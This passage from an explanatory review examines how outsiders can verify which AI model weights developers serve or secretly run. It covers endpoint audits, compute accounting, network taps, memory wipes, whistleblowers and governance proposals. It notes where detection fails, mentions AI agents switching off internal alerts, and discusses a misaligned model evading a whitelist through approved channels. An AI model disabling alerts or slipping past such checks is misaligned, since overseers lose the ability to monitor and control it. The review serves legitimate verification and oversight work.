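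Suppose that two reference answers match in 60 positions on average, as do two endpoint answers, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in only 55. Then *D* = 60 + 60 − 2 × 55 = 10. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recomputes *D*, repeating this 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give 10 or more, the p-value is 0.004. An auditor who flags endpoints with a p-value below 0.01 will wrongly flag at most about 1% of those that match the reference.

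In simulations with a 5% limit on false alarms, the test detected reduced-precision and watermarked copies with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Chance alone would explain fewer than one of the eleven. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Many of those endpoints have since closed or changed, so the results describe the market as it was in 2024.

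### What a positive result means

A low p-value means that answers from two identical sources would rarely differ as much as the tested ones did. It does not identify the cause, which could be different weights, lower precision, an added system prompt or a software fault. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several services with their own copies of two small models on 100 questions, with random word choice switched off. The outputs never matched exactly, so auditors compare statistical patterns across many answers instead of looking for identical text.

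The probability that an endpoint is honest also depends on how common substitution is, so a p-value does not give that probability. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried Gao and colleagues' test on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of them with a substitute model. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed substitutes 18.67% of the time. If 20 of 1,000 endpoints used a substitute, a test with these error rates would flag about 16 of them, along with 46 honest ones. Testing the flagged endpoints again with new prompts would leave about 13 substitutes and two honest endpoints, but only if the false alarms were due to chance. An honest endpoint with an unusual system prompt would probably be flagged every time.

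Passing is weaker evidence than failing. It means only that the auditor found no difference with these prompts and this number of answers.

### Subtle and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on a model's text output detect small changes poorly. Classifiers they trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copies did no better than guessing, although similar classifiers had earlier told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Gao and colleagues' test worked on larger models when an 8-bit copy answered every question. When the copy answered only 20% of them, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag an honest one.

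The probabilities a model assigns to each token are much more informative than the text it produces. But many services don't reveal them, and the auditor still needs a reference copy of the model for comparison.

Very short answers can be enough to detect an entirely different model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for answers such as a random number, a colour or a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The survey of 326,047 responses cost $34.44.

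Bruckner measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (the same frequencies) to 1 (no answers in common). The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 when two companies served what both said was the same model, and 0.46 between different models. In 10 of the 34 pairs said to be the same model, the answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner does not treat these cases as fraud, since updated weights or acceptable reductions in precision could explain them. The method excludes models that always reason before they answer, which limits its use on the strongest models.

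Partial substitution is harder to detect because most of the answers are genuine. Honest companies also choose their own settings, such as the temperature (how random the choice of words is), penalties for repetition and default system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for these differences by asking how surprising each answer is to the model that the endpoint claims to serve. For an answer of *L* tokens, the auditor's copy computes

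*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. An ordinary answer from the claimed model scores near zero.

The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores of the answers come closest to adding up to zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift every score in the same direction. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, it runs the same procedure on its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 combinations of legitimate settings. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and type of request.

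The test's results depend heavily on the list of legitimate settings. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off this list, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of trials with short answers. A signed manifest that includes the serving settings would give an auditor a more reliable list.

| Study | What the auditor needs | Answers per test | Detection rate | False alarms |
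|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text, and a reference to sample from | About 250 from each side | Median 77.4% for altered copies | 5% |
| Cai and colleagues, classifier | Text from both versions | 10,000 per version for training, 1,000 for checking | About 50% of answers classified correctly, the same as guessing | Not reported separately |
| Bruckner | One-word answers, and a trusted endpoint for the same model | About 600 | 92.7% for a different model | 7.3% |
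| Bruckner, shorter test | The same | About 120 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| Mei and colleagues | Text, and the claimed model's weights | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers substituted | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

Mei and colleagues' test had detection rates of 42%, 33% and zero in the other three settings, which all involved the previous release of the same model. In the worst case, the test caught at most 7% of substitutions even when the older release gave a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness for safety audits, because a developer's next version may resemble the audited one far more than a competitor's model does.

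### OpenAI's configuration labels

OpenAI has offered outsiders a more direct clue, a code called system_fingerprint that one of its programming interfaces returns with each answer. OpenAI says in its documentation that the code identifies the configuration of the system that handled the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign of change. OpenAI assigns the code itself, so unlike Bruckner's measurements, it is not a fingerprint of the model's behaviour.

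Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable label. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in groups of 100, with the same prompt, random seed and settings, from one account and one network address.

| Model name | Different codes | Share of answers with the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
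| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Model names that include a date are supposed to refer to a fixed version of the model, but the codes on their answers changed too. Two answers picked at random from the gpt-4.1 sample had at most a 7.2% chance of carrying the same code.

Because the requests were identical, the variation must have come from OpenAI's side. It shows that the serving configuration kept changing, but does not by itself show that the weights changed. OpenAI does not publish what the codes mean, and the same weights could produce many codes on servers with different hardware or software. The overlaps fit what OpenAI says about its model names. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version, which it was supposed to point to, and none with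 the other two dated versions.

The code is also on its way out. OpenAI has marked it as deprecated, and its newer interface does not return it.

### When nobody outside has the weights

An outsider has no reference copy of a closed model, so Zhang and colleagues tested resellers against the developers' official services. They examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. For 11 of them, the answers to a set of identifying questions most closely resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. But this approach can't check the developer's own service, since that service is the reference.

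Comparing a served model with published ones occasionally gives a clue to its origin. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from one model typically are. Such a match is only weak evidence of origin, because an NVIDIA model known to derive from Llama was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model in the survey.

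An auditor can instead compare an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly from request to request, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. They found 37 suspected changes, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The monitoring took place in 2025, before Ristea and Mavroudis collected their codes, so the two results don't conflict. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it requires.

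*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts that give two possible first tokens almost exactly equal probability. Even at temperature zero, rounding differences then make the answer vary. A slight change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so only one of the answers still appears. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time.

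The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected the name of an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Neither method identifies the model or distinguishes new weights from new serving software. If a developer had served the wrong model from the first day, the model's answers could still be consistent.

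The auditor can link later answers to the audited weights by recording reference answers during the audit, when it knows that the committed model is running. Gao and colleagues' test would need about 250 answers, and Bruckner's full set of questions would need about 1,200 one-word answers. The auditor should use the system prompt and settings that customers will get, or the test will flag harmless differences after release. It should also record the answers over several days and on several servers, so that the reference includes ordinary variation.

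Recorded answers limit the auditor to questions it has already asked. A custodian with a copy of the weights could run new questions and compute the probabilities that Mei and colleagues' test requires. Even with a good reference, such tests are weak evidence when a developer is determined to pass them. They are more useful for noticing unannounced changes by developers that are not trying to hide anything. A regulator could also use a detected difference as grounds for demanding an exact rerun.

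## Finding models that were never committed

Tests through a public interface cover only the models a developer offers publicly. A developer could commit to such a model, deposit it and pass every rerun while its staff and AI agents used a stronger, undisclosed model. To rule this out, a verifier must examine the hardware. Baker and colleagues reason that data and algorithms take up little space and electricity has too many other uses, whereas the most capable models need thousands of chips that do little except AI. A verifier who can explain what all those chips were doing can be fairly confident that they are not running a large undeclared model.

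### Four subgoals and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide computing into declared and undeclared, with two subgoals for the verifier in each category. The verifier must confirm that declared results were produced as claimed (1A) and follow the rules (1B), that no other large job ran in the declared data centres (2A), and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips (2B).

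Commitments, reruns and training proofs help with 1A, and safety tests help with 1B. Finding a model that the developer never committed to falls under 2A and 2B. A cheating developer will violate the subgoal where the verifier is least likely to notice. If the verifier would catch 95% of violations of the first three subgoals but only 30% of hidden data centres, such a developer has little more than a 30% chance of being caught.

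Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records from each chip of what it has run | Shows the computation directly | Current chips are probably not secure enough, and a rival may distrust their makers |
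| Network taps | Devices that record data passing between chips or servers | Can work with existing chips | The most thorough versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Readings of power, temperature and the like | Can work with existing chips | The verifier has to infer the computation from outside |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | Needs no new technology | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalties |
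| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Needs no new technology | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Works without the developer's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers work in different ways, so a fault in one need not affect the others. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and failed independently, at least one would expose it 87.5% of the time. The first three layers still need a lot of engineering, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until that work is done. Security features in chips may also be the slowest to fix, since flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

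All of this concerns large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Subgoal 2A is largely a matter of bookkeeping. In compute accounting, the verifier measures how long the chips were active and checks that the declared jobs explain nearly all of that time. Electricity meters on the servers can supply the first figure. For the second, the verifier can calculate

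chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency).

Efficiency is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. It is always below 100%, partly because chips have to wait for data.

A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Each chip can perform up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The developer has declared one training run and its service to users, and the verifier has confirmed how many operations each used.

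| Use | Operations | Assumed efficiency | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 4.0 million |
| Declared answers to users | 7.2 × 10²³ | 10% | 2.0 million |
| Idle, according to the meters | None | Not applicable | 0.2 million |
| Unexplained | Unknown | Unknown | 1.0 million |
| **Total available** | | | **7.2 million** |

The missing million chip-hours equal about 1,390 chips running all month. At 40% efficiency, they could perform 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for an undeclared training run a quarter the size of the declared one.

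But if the developer's training run reached only 32% efficiency, it took 5 million chip-hours and nothing is missing. Baker and colleagues report that efficiency can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A verifier will flag honest developers with slow programs if it assumes a high figure, and overlook undeclared work if it assumes a low one. The verifier can narrow the range with data from similar jobs on similar machines. It can also help slow developers improve their software, which would save them money.

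The verifier can also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, although the energy per operation varies with the type of job, the temperature and the age of the chip. Another check is to compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same idea to the electric current into an NVIDIA H200. Researchers now have a public set of such recordings, some of which contain training hidden in declared serving, so they can measure how often a check finds the hidden training. This will be harder in a data centre that runs many jobs at once on thousands of chips.

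Another tradeoff is how many sensors to install. One sensor per chip would give the smallest errors but would require making and installing millions, since NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

Even precise compute accounting will miss small jobs. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. At 40% efficiency, that is about 420 chip-hours, or 0.006% of the total in the example. Compute accounting can therefore expose a large secret training run, but probably not a secret variant of a declared model. Detecting a variant requires records of individual jobs.

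### Hashing everything that crosses the network

Cankaya proposed a way to collect such records in June 2026, in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is meant for rival states such as the United States and China, and for data centres that already exist. The system has seven steps:

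1. Inspectors draw a boundary around a group of servers and put a network tap, a device that copies traffic, on every link across it. For a service that answers users, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips.
2. The tap hashes everything that crosses the link, a few packets at a time, without interpreting any of it.
3. The tap signs the hashes, and an optical splitter sends them to both sides. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending out nothing else.
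4. The developer keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which job. The verifier has only the hashes.
5. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer brings the matching data into a sealed evaluation room inside its own facility.
6. At least three separate sets of computers in the room check the data against the hashes, rerun the job and apply the agreed rules. The developer trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
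7. If the computers agree, both sides receive the result, which normally contains little more than the hashes that the verifier picked.

With an ordinary commitment, the developer decides which files to hash, so a model that it leaves out never appears in any record. A network tap hashes everything that passes through it. If an undeclared model's weights arrive over the network, or its prompts and answers leave that way, the verifier has their hashes before anyone decides what to declare. The verifier can then pick a hash and ask for the matching data, and the developer fails the check if it can't produce it. OpenAI's agents switched off internal alerts, but a developer's AI agents can't switch off a tap's recording. Shavit's chip snapshots also stop the developer from choosing what gets recorded, but they depend on firmware inside the chips, whereas the taps are separate devices that the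 verifier can supply.

Cankaya wants the evidence to support a whitelist of models that a developer may run. In the sample rules, developers commit to every checkpoint and may deploy only whitelisted models, even internally. The evaluation room reruns a sampled job with the model that the developer names, and checks whether that model is on the list and whether the output matches. An unlisted model would fail one of these checks. If 3,000 random jobs all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the jobs were false.

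Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room. For a model with 13 billion weights, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.028%. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance, if the computation needed per proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in tests on smaller models.

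Cankaya's design duplicates the computers because of experience in nuclear arms control, where researchers tried for three decades to build electronic devices that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Each side needs to trust only its own computers, which check one another. The only parts both sides have to trust are ones without computing logic, such as optical splitters, in which two glass fibres are fused together. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope.

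Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) had already applied the same principle to the taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. In their design, processors from parties that distrust each other check each other's hashes. Much of the basic equipment is in commercial use. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store trading traffic in Frankfurt. But no one has yet tested a complete system against a state that wants to defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues also leave open how to install the taps securely and power them.

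### Objections and replies

One reader commenting on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argued that exact reruns would place a heavy burden on all developers, honest or not. All their software, including closed programs from chip makers, would have to give repeatable results, and any update could break this without warning. In the reader's view, this burden would give developers a reason to move their work to unmonitored machines.

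Cankaya replied that common serving programs already give the same results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for serving, but not for training, where each step depends on everything before it. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on serving and audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. But the critic may be too pessimistic about training. DeepSeek made training repeatable for its V4 model, and Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini on fully deterministic infrastructure. Both are large companies that control their own software, so this is limited evidence that the many developers covered by a treaty could do the same.

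False alarms may be harder to deal with. A mismatch can come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the evaluation software, and the cause can't be identified from the mismatch alone. Some rules also require judgement. Cankaya proposes having AI inspectors read sampled outputs for signs of forbidden uses, and these inspectors will make mistakes. Suppose one job in 10,000 breaks the rules. If the inspectors catch every violation but wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent jobs, they will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Two readers worried that verifiers would get used to dismissing alarms, which would weaken the deterrent.

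Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand, so that both sides know the usual false alarms and their causes, and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the machines and finally partial penalties. One of the critics objected that no procedure can attribute an alarm reliably if the detector itself is too noisy. That seems right for rules about how people use a model, but the whitelist is less exposed to the problem because checking whether a model's hash is on a list requires no judgment. With exact reruns, the remaining false alarms should come mainly from faulty hardware, missing data and incorrect records, which the parties can investigate by repeating the job.

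Another reader asked whether the system would rule out training in several data centres at once, since the weights would constantly travel between them. The reader suggested monitoring every data centre involved and requiring the hashes leaving one to match the hashes arriving at another. Recording all of this data would be expensive because there is so much of it, so Cankaya would instead take random samples from the optical links, without letting the developer know which link is next. Cankaya also expects future data centres to be big enough to make such training mostly unnecessary.

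The most fundamental objection is that a model may break the rules even when its developer follows them. Cankaya's design accounts for two possible cheats, both groups of people who fear getting caught, but a misaligned model may have no such fear. If it is on the whitelist and works through approved channels, its traffic will produce correct hashes and its jobs will pass every rerun. The taps would reliably record what the model sent, and investigators could search that record afterwards, but someone would first have to suspect the model. AI inspectors might notice harmful behaviour in a sample, with the same risk of false alarms. The whitelist's protection against such a model therefore depends on the quality of the safety tests used to decide which models belong on it.

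### Memory wipes and compartments

A tap can't show whether a server's memory already held a model when the tap was installed, but a memory wipe would erase any model that was there. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes the firm's method. The verifier sends random numbers until they fill the whole memory, then asks for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a server that returns all of them has no room for anything else. After the wipe, the developer would reload only whitelisted models.

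Amodo wants a wipe to take minutes and has tried one on a tray of H200 GPUs. As one participant in an online discussion understood its first results, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 TB unwiped, enough space for about 120 copies of an 810 GB model. Solid-state drives seem to be the main problem. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the drives. Another participant suggested keeping the drives outside the racks, which might shorten the wipe to about 43 minutes. Until an approach like this works, a wipe can't rule out a hidden model.

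*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and colleagues, proposes a different method, which would let a verifier confirm, without reading any confidential data, that a data centre isn't training a frontier model. The method relies on a difference between using a model and training one. A service that answers users does many small, separate jobs. Given the fixed weights and code, anyone can reproduce one answer from a short input with a modest amount of computation. Reuter and colleagues call this kind of work compartmentalized. Reproducing a step in a large training run also requires the current state of the training, which changes constantly and depends on all the earlier steps.

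The verifier would limit the input, output and computation of each job, then check random jobs against these limits. One of the researchers gave rough figures in an online discussion. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB, while the state of a training run for a very large model takes up 10 to 20 TB, or 5 to 10 million times as much. Training on a trillion tokens, which is little for a frontier model, would exceed a million-token limit by a factor of a million. Because these gaps are so large, the verifier could set generous limits that honest services would rarely reach.

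Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to pass them. If they are right, a verifier could use the checks to rule out such a run with very little disclosure from the data centre. The checks would not show that the model in use is an approved one, so the verifier would still have to compare the fixed weights with the whitelist.

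Most of these ideas have reached the pilot stage. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a system that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so the site provides better evidence than demonstrations by companies that build the equipment.

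### Chips outside the declared data centres

Taps and meters can't detect an undeclared data centre. When a reader pointed this out, Cankaya agreed that the problem is very important but left it out of the design because its solutions seem more political than technical.

Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample, and could exempt people who own only a few chips. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to trace, though inspectors could still find many. Satellite images, financial records and suppliers of cooling or electrical equipment might reveal a suspicious site, which inspectors could then visit. None of these clues is reliable alone, but a large data centre also needs builders, guards, maintenance crews and suppliers, any of whom may know that it exists.

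### Asking the people who know

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can start long before the technical layers are ready, because they need no new equipment. They also cover all four subgoals. An engineer may know about an undeclared model, a technician about an unlisted server room, and an accountant about an unexplained payment. Anyone who helps to defeat a tap or a sensor also becomes a potential witness.

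Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three frontier models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others, such as data-centre staff. Far fewer people would know about a secret project, but there could still be enough of them to make a report likely. If 50 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 64%. Real employees influence one another, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

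A state may watch its citizens' phones and computers, which makes ordinary anonymous tip lines unsafe. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building that the verifier has secured. Everyone would go for the same length of time, so that a visit would not identify a whistleblower.

During the visit, an employee could read the developer's declarations about the employee's own work and say whether they are true. The document would stay on a supervised computer, and neither side's representatives would see the employee's screen. The verifier would take away only a hash of the document, which it could use to confirm that the employee had read the same declaration that the developer submitted elsewhere. An engineer could therefore expose a false training history or a missing model without having seen the verifier's technical evidence.

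Money can encourage reports. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. A similar scheme for AI should pay only for allegations that someone can confirm independently, or it will attract false ones. Asylum might matter more than money to a person who reports on their own government.

Interviews, by contrast, do not depend on employees wanting to reveal anything. Interviewers ask several people about the same project and look for answers that conflict with one another or with the declarations. The two sides would agree on the topics beforehand to protect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

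Automation may weaken both methods. If AI agents take over most of the engineering and only 10 people know about a secret model instead of 50, the same calculation puts the chance of a report at 18%, down from 64%. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could be required to train these agents to report violations and refuse to help with them. Someone could remove that training but would then be another potential witness.

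## What proposals and laws have asked developers to hand over

Deposits, exact reruns and network taps all need the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to cooperate. Most proposals from researchers since 2023 would give an outside body some kind of hash of the weights. Lawmakers have so far asked mainly for documents and, in a few cases, for access to test a model.

### A forerunner from 2020

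*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI companies could not earn much trust through ethical principles, because outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. It said developers should instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test with evidence and arguments.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, makes ten recommendations, several of which anticipate later work on weights. It recommends that standards bodies specify requirements for audit trails, which are logs of how a developer built and ran a system. It also recommends that at least one developer account in detail for the computing power used in a single project, an early form of compute accounting. It does not recommend that developers hash their weights or give anyone a copy.

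### Hashes and registers since 2023

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* considers a developer that trains a model on licensed data, secretly trains it further on other data and releases the result. After checking the declared training run, the data trust would send a hash of the final weights to the cloud company hosting the model, which would check it against the weights the developer installs. A developer with its own data centre could avoid this check. The trust would then need access to the weights, perhaps in encrypted form, to compare the model's token probabilities with those of the public service. Developers sometimes add noise or watermarks to their models' outputs, which would make the comparison less precise.

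*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) proposes a trusted register of models, audits and findings. Users would receive cryptographic evidence that an answer came from a particular model on the register. In Shavit's 2023 framework, the developer gives the verifier hashes of training snapshots and keeps the weights.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes a public register for audits run inside secure hardware. Users would compare the registered certificate of the audited serving pipeline with the one that comes with each answer. Any change to the pipeline breaks the match, so the scheme works poorly if developers update their models more often than auditors can test them. Users would also need a simple warning, like the one browsers show for websites without a security certificate. It is still unclear what a model register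 should contain and how anyone could verify the entries.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by Scher and Thiergart for MIRI, proposes using secure hardware to hash the weights and code during training, evaluation and deployment so that an inspector can compare the results. It estimates that this would take one to four years to develop. The report also addresses the problem that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, which would make exact hashes fail to match. A tamper-resistant record of changes could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one, but not how much the difference matters.

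*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a register that stores each model's fingerprint with the name of its creator, its test results and the computing power that went into it. It also suggests a way to check which model a chip has loaded, even if someone has broken the chip's security. The verifier would send a random challenge that a chip can answer within about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model is already in its memory. Loading a model takes seconds or longer, so a developer running a different one could not swap in the declared model in time. Challenging every declared chip at once would prevent one chip from answering for another. Harack and colleagues leave the design of the challenge to future work.

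Harack and colleagues also propose delayed disclosure for states that are reluctant to reveal much at first. A state commits to sensitive information now, such as the locations of its facilities, and opens the commitment later. The delay can shrink over time. They call this cryptographic escrow, although no custodian receives the information. They warn that a false entry could go unnoticed for a long time unless the state has to open some randomly chosen entries.

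The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, focuses more on computing power than on weights. In the scheme it describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check the notification before providing the chips. The brief also mentions cryptographic audit trails and neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together, but it does not call for developers to hash or deposit weights. Expert estimates of what it would take to develop hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

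Cankaya's 2026 working paper for MIRI contains the broadest demand for commitments. One of its sample rules would require developers to commit, with at least one independent governing body, to all checkpoints, the training data used between them, scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and everything else used to run the model. Cankaya offers the rule as an example of what rival states might agree on, not as treaty text.

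The most recent proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test their models and inspect their safety practices. The developers would also publish safety frameworks, report incidents and file quarterly disclosures on how far AI has automated their research. The proposal does not require them to hand over a copy of the weights or a hash of them.

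| Proposal | Hash | Copy of the weights | Access for testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* | Final weights, to the cloud company | Possibly an encrypted copy, to the trust | Queries to the public service | Proof of the training run |
| *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* | Cryptographic evidence of which model answered | No | Audits | Register of models, audits and findings |
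| Shavit | Snapshots from chips, and the transcript | Only on a cluster both sides trust | Not the main aim | Training transcript, kept by the developer |
| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | Certificate of the audited pipeline | No, the model stays in secure hardware | Audits inside that hardware | Public audit register |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | At training, evaluation and deployment | No | Tests in secure hardware | Trail of changes to the model |
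| Harack and colleagues | Fingerprint of every registered model | In a neutral data centre, for checks | In the same centre | Test results and computing power |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | No | No | Possible with confidential computing | Notice before training, and audit trails |
| Cankaya | Every checkpoint, training data and scaffolds | No, files stay at the developer's site | Standard tests before approval | Network traffic, kept by the developer |
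| ARI | No | No | Government examiners | Safety frameworks, incidents and quarterly disclosures |

Few of these proposals would let the weights leave the developer, and those that do set strict conditions. In the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe, nothing would normally enter or leave unless both sides agreed. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains that the developer's hardware would commit to its data with hashes as it runs, and the neutral centre would later use those hashes to check that it had received copies of the true files. Harack considers today's confidential computing good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a great power.

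### European law

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require developers of these models to hash their weights, deposit them or attest to what they are running, so the Commission cannot be sure that the model it examined is the one the public uses.

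The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes slightly closer to a commitment. Its documentation form has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash if the developer distributes the files or a web address if it runs a service. The developer of a closed model can therefore give a web address instead of a hash, and the weights served there may change from day to day.

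The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels:

- At the first level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information.
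- The second adds limited access to internal values, such as token probabilities, and substantial information about the model.
- The third gives full access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it, and comprehensive information.

Outside evaluators often have little time as well. Charnock and colleagues note that two of them, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also think it important that evaluators keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the tests. A hash could confirm that the old model is unchanged, but only for evaluators who receive the file.

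### American law and the June 2026 order

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The SB 53 framework must also describe how the developer guards unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. Neither law requires a developer to publish a hash, deposit a copy or attest to the weights on its servers. ARI counts three states with laws on safety frameworks and objects that these laws do not guarantee the frameworks are adequate. A legislature could add a hash to the required reports with little effort.

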